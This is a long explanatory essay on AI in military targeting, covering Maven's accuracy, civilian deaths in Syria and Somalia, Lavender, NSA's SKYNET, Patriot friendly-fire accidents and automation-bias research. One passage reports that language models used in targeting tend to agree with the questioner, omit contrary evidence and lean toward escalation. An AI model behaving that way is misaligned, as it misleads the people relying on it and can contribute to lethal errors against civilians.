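Ideally, the confidence scores should fall when this happens, so that analysts know to be careful. They do so reliably only if the detector stays *calibrated*, meaning that about 90 percent of labels with a score of 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other score. The formula in step 2 doesn't guarantee calibration, because it turns any large *z* into a score near 1, and training on one kind of picture doesn't ensure that *z* will be small when the detector is wrong about another kind.

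In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, but its stated confidence was 90 percent. An analyst who trusted that score would expect ten mistakes in a hundred such labels, but there would be about 75. Accepting only labels with a stated confidence of at least 90 percent would hardly help, because the wrong labels have high scores too.

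Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that programs become brittle in this way when too much of their data comes from one vantage point. Armed forces find this hard to avoid because they can't easily photograph an enemy's missiles from every side.

Simpson's account is a good illustration but weak evidence, since he did not say how many images were used or what counted as accurate. Military Times also overstated it in March 2026, writing that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", when Simpson was describing a test.

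### Maven's record

The first public accuracy figures for Maven were much higher than those reported later. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson's book puts the accuracy of the first generation of models under 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times under 10 percent. Both accounts could be true, because neither figure comes with a definition of accuracy and the conditions were different.

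Models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. After American staff gathered more satellite pictures and had technology companies retrain the models overnight, the software began to find the columns of tanks heading for Kyiv. On one day that year, staff using Maven passed Ukraine 267 possible targets.

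According to figures made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. Maven can process far more pictures than the analysts can, though, so part of its value was in showing them where to look.

False alerts also increase with the volume of material. Long after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce about 1,000 incorrect detections. If there were 50 real targets in that area and the software found them all, fewer than 5 percent of its detections would be correct.

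The newest figures mostly measure speed. The After-Action Report's *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI* recounts that an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) told Manson the agency can now classify a vessel three times faster than a human analyst. That helps a navy search an ocean, but faster classifications can still be wrong. The most recent public result on recognition itself is modest. In the summer of 2025, developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that Maven algorithms adapted for drones could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says automatic target recognition has not yet succeeded on the autonomous drones the military wanted it for.

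Vision models have improved greatly since 2017, and retraining clearly helped in Ukraine, so the early percentages probably understate how well a detector can perform in 2026 on terrain like that in its training images. There is no comparable public evidence that detectors have stopped performing worse in unfamiliar places. Anyone relying on a detector in a new country would have to test its performance there.

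### A van in Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching his compound. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi's account of Maven's role draws on Manson's book.

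Barakat Ahmad Barakat was in a van with two friends who were driving him home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right hand.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the minute before the strike from a redacted military report that NPR obtained by suing. At 11:26 pm, troops saw the van approach a junction where they had just fought armed men. It turned towards the compound, with soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to stop it. At 11:27, an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. At 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The van kept going, and the aircraft hit it.

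The military treated the driver's failure to stop as a sign of hostility. But hardly any driver could have understood the shots and stopped in that time, so an innocent driver was about as likely to keep going as a hostile one. A pilot had also reported secondary explosions and inferred that the van carried weapons, but the reviewers could not say what had exploded. Officials dropped an early claim that someone had fired from the van.

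An analyst who worked on the report recommended a top-secret annex explaining why the men counted as enemy fighters, if the intelligence supported that conclusion. Central Command later found no record that anyone had written one. The Pentagon maintained that the men were combatants and has not released the results of a second review. Larry Lewis, whose studies of civilian casualties in Afghanistan first drew attention to misidentification, told NPR that this was another case of it.

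If the alert was for this van, Maven's label was correct. There was a vehicle on the road, and an evaluator would score the alert as a success. People then added the label "enemy", and a detector's precision and recall for vehicles take no account of that step. (NPR's account does not mention Maven, so the connection between the alert and the van depends on Manson's reporting.)

Better detection can lead to more wrong attacks if judgement doesn't improve too. Suppose that 100 civilian vehicles pass near a series of raids, and that troops notice 50 of them and mistake 2 percent of those for threats. On average, they will attack one. If a detector helps them notice 90 and their judgement stays the same, the average rises to 1.8. The alert at Barisha was still useful, because the van might have carried a bomb, and an early alert can give troops time to stop a driver with a signal the driver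 will understand. But the troops there let the van travel 165 metres before giving any signal.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

One van isn't enough to tell whether Maven made strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. In an article produced jointly by The Intercept and Airwars, Shabibi looked for an answer in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars had recorded alleged American strikes there since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years on either side. The table gives the counts reported in Bot Mutiny and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

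| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths rose threefold mostly because there were more strikes. Had deaths per strike stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would still have raised deaths to about 60, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase. The rest reflects more harm per strike, but the evidence for that change is statistically weak because it compares about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) with about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four.

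The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had commanded American special operations forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for who could be a target had changed dramatically. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more mistakes, with or without new software. They took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven includes both strict and loose rules.

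It is also unclear how much anyone in Somalia used Maven at first. According to Kraus, special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it, and only gradually came to find it helpful with a contractor's assistance. Some of the strikes in the "after" column therefore probably did not involve AI. This weakens both the suggestion that Maven raised the death toll and any use of the numbers to show that it failed to protect civilians.

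A strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018 killed a woman and a child, whom the strike team had mistaken for a man, according to the military inquiry that The Intercept (2023) published. No detector is known to have contributed to the mistake. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports that the inquiry found faulty intelligence, rushed targeting and a strike cell whose members considered themselves inexperienced, yet concluded that the strike complied with the rules of engagement.

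As of February 2020, US Africa Command had admitted only those two civilian casualties in Somalia (The Intercept, 2020), so a comparison based on official figures from that time would have included almost no cases. Airwars' counts are much more informative, though they depend on what local sources report.

A proper test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes conducted without it under the same rules. Shabibi concedes that this is close to impossible because the Pentagon rarely says which strikes involved AI. It may not even keep a record, according to *We want to use it for everything* (March 2026). In one exception, reported by Airwars, Central Command's chief technology officer said in February 2024 that Maven had helped identify the targets of more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. The claim in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there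 is no evidence of AI reducing harm is fair, but the headline suggests that AI caused the rise in deaths, which the data can't show.

### How AI could reduce civilian harm

For *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen and classified how the harm occurred, to find specific problems that AI might solve. In one incident, a pilot had information about a threat but associated it with the wrong place, and attacked civilians and friendly troops. A program that compared the threat's reported position with the place under attack could in principle warn the pilot. This approach is more useful than a general promise of precision because each proposal addresses a specific error that someone can test for, but it doesn't show how often AI would help.

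The best public example of how detection software could help comes from a near miss. Just before a drone strike, a shepherd walked into view, and an analyst took 40 seconds to spot him. When the Maven team ran its software on the same video, it detected him in under a second. When people have only seconds to call off a missile, that difference could save a life. But this was a single clip, chosen because a person was in it, and the account gives no estimate of how many false alerts the same setting would produce over a night of watching.

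A member of the Maven team wrote that the ten people killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Google let its Maven contract lapse in 2019 after employees protested. The claim is plausible for one of the two mistakes made that day. A detector might have flagged the child visible two minutes before launch, in time for someone to stop the strike. But a vehicle detector would have labelled the white Corolla correctly, as Maven did with a vehicle at Barisha, without revealing that the car belonged to a charity worker.

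Software that compares records might do more to prevent such wrong labels. Some targeting experts hope software will automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review, according to The Decoder. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) points out that the Minab school had a public website with photographs of its pupils, so it would have been an easy case. A family sheltering in a house has no website, so the check would protect institutions much better than homes.

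Opponents reply that any lives AI saves on each strike may be offset by the additional strikes it makes possible. If software halved the deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by half. Kraus considers the net effect on civilians unclear, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. AI has been shown to spot a person in a video faster than people can. Commanders decide whether to use the time gained to check the target or to move on to another.

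### What language models now do

So far they have chosen speed. By 2026 Maven combined 179 data feeds, and the military had added language models, which work on text and can summarise reports, compare records and draft plans. CSIS lists computer-vision detections and generative AI as separate functions of the software. Manson likewise says that the language models in the Iran war were not finding targets in imagery but speeding up the steps around a decision. According to Hudson, the military used Maven together with Anthropic's Claude to process classified intelligence, suggest coordinates and rank targets. (After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's use, the Pentagon wanted Claude out of Maven, and Palantir faced the job of removing it.)

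With language models, Maven's processing capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026), which also reports Manson's warning that the ability to cross-check is eroding. In an interview published in late March, Manson cited Central Command's figure of about 7,800 targets struck in Iran since the war began, a number Maven could process in less than two days at the higher rate.

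Fast output can also contain errors that a count of targets does not show. In DASH-2, a 2025 Air Force exercise, staff working by hand produced three plans for a set of strikes in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense reported that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Checking the plans takes far longer than the AI took to write them.

Language models make different mistakes from detectors. When a detector mistakes a rock for a building, an analyst can look at the same picture and disagree. A language model's summary may contain a made-up fact or accurately repeat an outdated report, and the reader can't tell which without checking the source. Manson adds that such models tend to agree with the person asking and that several studies have found a tendency towards escalation. If an officer asks why a compound is a headquarters, the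 answer may list the supporting evidence and omit evidence against it, such as a bakery on the site.

Some in the Pentagon have tried to contain these errors by adding safeguards to the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each question. Manson told NPR (2026) that one instruction has the model check whether its answer would escalate a conflict. People there assured her that this controls the errors rather well, but she thought it needed continual testing. Such a check may catch a reckless recommendation, but it can't correct a false target label if the model can only check the label against the record that contains it.

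## Why people approve wrong machine labels

According to Bloomberg's sources, some staff at Central Command relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output against other evidence, or without looking for any. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong output, such as firing at an airliner that a computer has labelled a missile, while an *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff made both errors, since they accepted Maven's recommendation of the school and failed to act on stale intelligence because Maven hadn't flagged it.

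*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's correct output in favour of one's own worse judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. But the Navy's inquiry found that the system had recorded a climbing aircraft while crew members reported a descending one, so they may have misread the display rather than distrusted it.

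A reviewer can approve a wrong label without being biased. If a classifier is right 95 percent of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 80 percent of the time, a reviewer with no other information should accept the classifier's labels, and will be wrong one time in twenty. Approving a wrong label is bias when the reviewer had evidence against the label or could easily have got some.

People probably approve wrong labels partly to save effort, since accepting a label already on the screen is easier than checking it. They probably also come to trust a system that is right day after day, and so check it less. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People may also feel less responsible for letting a machine's label stand than for overruling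 it, because letting it stand can feel less like a decision and people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

All of these causes could have contributed to two accidents involving the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. It shot down two friendly jets within two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. A Patriot radar follows objects in the sky and a computer classifies each one. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the laboratory's study of the two accidents.

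At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. It fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the British inquiry, explains why the Patriot computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's flight path met them as the aircraft began its descent. A friendly aircraft can normally show that it is friendly by answering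 an electronic query, called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), but the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

| What could have exposed the error | Why it did not |
|---|---|
| An encrypted IFF query | The Tornado's equipment did not answer |
| An unencrypted IFF query | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Other units' picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, leaving it with a radio relay through a neighbour |
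| Waiting for the flight path to change | The Army had trained the crew to fire early |

The crew queried the aircraft and got no reply. But the computer's label was already based partly on the lack of a reply, so the crew's check mostly repeated the same evidence. The unencrypted query might not have helped either, if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's IFF completely.

Waiting was the most promising option. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the label had been right, the crew could have been killed while they waited. Training had already taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms.

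*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence. The Ministry of Defence agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it listed the rules, the broad criteria and the training as contributory factors. The ministry's explanation is more useful, because IFF equipment will sometimes fail and a defence system has to cope when it does.

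After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a human check. As Hawley describes it, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

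Central Command's summary of its investigation gives a different version, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The summary did not explain how anyone could have confused a jet with a much faster missile. Hawley's account does, but he published it more than a decade later, and the accident vindicated his 1992 warning to the Army about automatic mode. If he is right about the interference and it affected both batteries, the second battery's report did not confirm the first.

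The crews had some reason to trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of the nine did any damage. But Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that US units made only 11 engagements, and 18 percent of them were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board concluded that a largely automatic procedure, suited to heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

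Hawley found that the Army also had warnings from operational tests, in which the software misclassified objects, but that this information never reached operator training. The Army's classified inquiries, which he quotes, criticised training based on "rote drills" and a "blind faith in technology". According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air "have atrophied".

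It is therefore hard to say how much of this was automation bias. Hawley thinks the operators relied too much on the machine, but also did what the Army had taught them. Kahn and colleagues treat these as separate problems. If an organisation instructs people in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault and the individual operator may not be biased. Warning a Patriot crew about automation bias would have done little good while its doctrine was still to fire early and trust the system.

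The US Navy had a comparable accident on 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the first sign of serious trouble came when the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as an anti-ship missile. The person who doubted the target in Kandahar in 2010 was also a lawyer. Two cases are too few to generalize about lawyers, but neither lawyer had helped produce the label or had to rely on it in combat.

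### Experiments with wrong advice

After an accident, nobody can know what the crew would have done without the machine, but experiments can compare people with and without one. The usual starting point is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students in a simulated flight task monitored gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that the gauges contradicted.

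Professionals can be just as vulnerable to wrong labels. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers scored 82 and 46 percent. Experience evidently helped, but that group had only five readers, and they still misrated most of the wrongly labelled cases. The figures do not show how well anyone would have done unaided, so harder cases could explain some of the drop.

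The largest study of a military task found smaller effects. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants learned three distinguishing features, two on the wings and one on the tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then classified ten more aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each and some of the features partly or fully hidden. After each answer, most received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

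Participants switched most often when the advice came from a supposedly well-tested AI. Bias also varied with knowledge of AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little experience tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers AI advice on the easier aircraft, where a participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

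| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, estimated for trials where the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch although the AI was right, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the more useful measure of automation bias because it includes only cases where the advice was wrong. In those cases, the advice misled the cadets about one time in twelve and the public nearly one time in five.

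The last row is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. They describe the analysis as covering advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, and someone who was already right had no reason to switch. Each participant had five easy trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the public sample should have produced about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 easy trials with AI advice, whether or not the AI agreed. The table in the paper lists 1,592. About half of the advice was correct, so 45 percent of all trials would be around 90 percent of those with correct advice. It is unlikely that people rejected good advice that consistently, and most of them had probably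 just kept a correct answer.

Military training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets were much better at the task. The public's practice score was 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background. But the cadets had also chosen to attend a military academy and to answer the survey, and they took the test three years after the public did. Selection, discipline, education and practice are all part of attending West Point, and any of them could have made the difference.

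The two studies also seem to disagree about whether knowing about AI helps. Horowitz and Kahn found that it made a considerable difference across 9,000 people, whereas in the West Point comparison a participant's AI background did not significantly predict automation bias. These results may not conflict, because the West Point analysis tested for a straight-line relationship and could miss bias that first rises with knowledge and then levels off or falls. It also had only 870 observations, all from young people who had been to university. The cadets did pay more attention to how well tested the source was, which is sensible if the tests resembled real use. They switched nearly twice as often for a source with extensive testing, while the matched public sample hardly distinguished between more and less tested sources.

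Neither aircraft study supports much optimism about real targeting. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so they had their own judgment to defend, whereas the Patriot crew saw the computer's symbol first. The design also couldn't measure errors of omission, which may have been the more important kind at Minab. Finally, participants risked nothing by misjudging an aircraft, while the Patriot crew thought a missile was about to kill them.

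### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

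Sources said that early in the war the Israeli army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. An extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) describes officers as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was male. One source, quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, described having "zero added-value as a human". Another said that the list contained 37,000 people at its peak. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all of them in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

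The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports an alleged error rate of 10 percent. By the magazine's account, this came from a manual check of several hundred names, so it is the share of marked people whom the checkers judged not to be militants, and it depends on how well they could identify militants. If the same rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list.

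The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected most of this. In its reply to the Guardian, which also published the officers' claims, the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) added that an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a person's inclusion in Lavender can never be the sole basis for an attack.

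The two accounts contradict each other on what the software does. A Washington Post investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, supports the officers. It found that Lavender gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. That is a prediction in the ordinary sense, though the score is a real probability only if the system is calibrated. The accounts of the review are easier to reconcile, because the IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly consistent and says the open question is what happens after the machine's initial analysis. The IDF's requirement for an independent examination doesn't show that one took place, and testimony from six anonymous officers isn't enough to establish how common the 20-second approvals were.

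Citing the Post's investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviewers spent only seconds on each target was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. But the same investigation found that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or from a machine. A commander who can't tell which it was is poorly placed to decide how much confidence to require. If commanders knowingly accepted a 10 percent error rate, though, the approvals resulted more from policy than from psychology, as was partly the case with the Patriot.

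The officers' words suggest that bias also contributed. One, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists*, had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism". Another account, in the Guardian's interviews, was that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier". This is understandable, since a grieving person may well doubt their own judgement. But the software can only be impartial about the data it receives, and if the phone number is wrong, it will still identify the wrong man. The officers also described constant pressure to produce more targets, which would have discouraged anyone from checking further.

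The check they described would have been inadequate even without that pressure. Suppose 10 of 100 people on a list are not militants, and all the militants are men. If half of the 10 are women, checking the target's sex catches five mistakes and leaves five wrong names among the remaining 95. If all 10 are men, it catches none, because among men, sex gives no evidence of who is a militant.

Checking only whether the target is male does not test whether he is a combatant, even if the reviewer spends twenty minutes on it instead of twenty seconds. The reviewer would need to check something that could differ between a militant and a civilian whom the software has mistaken for one, such as whether the man still uses the phone that put him on the list.

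## Why rare errors, haste and shared data weaken review

Even a reviewer who checks the right thing will miss some wrong labels. How many get through depends on the number of candidates a classifier screens (N), the base rate of real targets among them (b), the *false positive rate* (f), which is the share of non-targets it wrongly flags, and the *catch rate* (c), which is the share of those wrong flags that reviewers stop:

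wrong approvals = N(1 − b) × f × (1 − c).

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are real targets. It flags 90 of the targets. Its false positive rate is only 2 percent, so it also flags 198 of the other 9,900 vehicles. More than two-thirds of its 288 flags are therefore wrong.

If reviewers pass every true flag and catch 90 percent of the false ones, they approve about 20 wrong targets along with the 90 right ones. If they catch only half of the false flags, they approve 99 wrong targets, more than half of the total. Review doesn't make up for a very low base rate. If only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles are real targets, reviewers who catch 90 percent of the false flags still approve about twice as many wrong targets as right ones.

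### Looking for couriers among 55 million phones

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced a far lower base rate when it searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a set of NSA slides that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked, describes the method. Analysts began with seven phones belonging to known couriers and looked for phones used in similar ways among about 55 million that had appeared in Pakistan and stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan.

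The analysts' best classifier was a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the data. To test it, they left out one courier's phone at a time, trained the classifier on the other six and a random sample of phones, and checked whether it could pick out the phone they had left out. They assumed that the randomly chosen phones all belonged to innocent people.

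At a setting that missed half the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the other phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", which brought the rate down to 0.008 percent. Across 55 million phones, the first rate gives about 99,000 false flags and the second about 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers (an invented number), the program would find 500, so about one flag in 200 would be right at the first rate and one in ten at the second.

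The analysts also ran the program on all 55 million phones. Six of the 100 highest-scoring phones were ones the agency had already marked for surveillance, 46 times as many as in a random hundred. This is good evidence that the program could rank phones usefully, but it doesn't explain why the other 94 scored highly. People can also have a courier's habits for innocent reasons. Another leaked slide, which The Intercept published in 2015, shows a high score for Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, whose job included travelling to meet militants.

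Critics doubted the error rates themselves. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball, who called the methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in the training. There were also only seven known couriers, so the setting that "misses half" of them depends on how one or two phones happened to score, and a different seven could have given a very different false positive rate.

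The claim about thousands of deaths is much weaker. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* reported similar criticism of the training data and validation, but its headline answered the question with "probably not". The slides do not connect a score to a strike. A second set, NSA's *SKYNET*, mentions "analytic triage" and results that analysts had promoted, so people apparently sorted the output before anyone acted on it. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* adds that the slides may date from 2011 or 2012, and that nobody outside the agency knows whether it later refined or dropped the method.

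Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that the United States killed people based on metadata (records of calls and locations, without the content). Phone records evidently mattered in some strikes, but he did not say that these scores did. The share of false flags that analysts caught is unknown. If they had reviewed all 99,000 and stopped 99 percent, 990 innocent people would still have passed.

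### Rare mistakes are harder to catch

Experiments on visual search suggest that the catch rate would fall as false flags became rarer, although the examples so far hold it constant. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed volunteers cluttered pictures, similar to X-rays of luggage, and asked whether each contained a tool. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned to expect nothing and gave up looking sooner. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

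Some of these misses may have happened because people were used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. But in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that it persisted in harder searches.

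Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added a test set of mammograms to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same set on its own, with cancer in half the cases, they missed 12 percent.

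People reviewing a classifier's flags are looking for wrong labels, which are rare. A more accurate classifier makes them rarer, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles and 90 true flags, with miss rates taken from the experiment with the tools.

| False positive rate | False flags | Share of all flags that are false | Share of false flags missed | Wrong approvals |
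|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91% | 90 | 50% | 7% | 6.3 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 16% | 1.6 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1% | 30% | 0.3 |

The best classifier in the table still leads to the fewest wrong approvals, so the rarity effect doesn't justify using a worse one. But although the best classifier makes about 90 times fewer mistakes, wrong approvals fall only by a factor of 21. A commander who assumed that reviewers would still catch 93 percent of mistakes would expect fewer than 0.1 wrong approvals but get 0.3.

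The miss rates are only a rough guide, because judging whether a label is right differs from searching for a hidden tool. Some evidence also points the other way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., 2018), people viewed a series of faces and called more of the neutral ones threatening as threatening faces became rarer. A reviewer who behaved like this would become more suspicious of good labels as bad ones became rarer.

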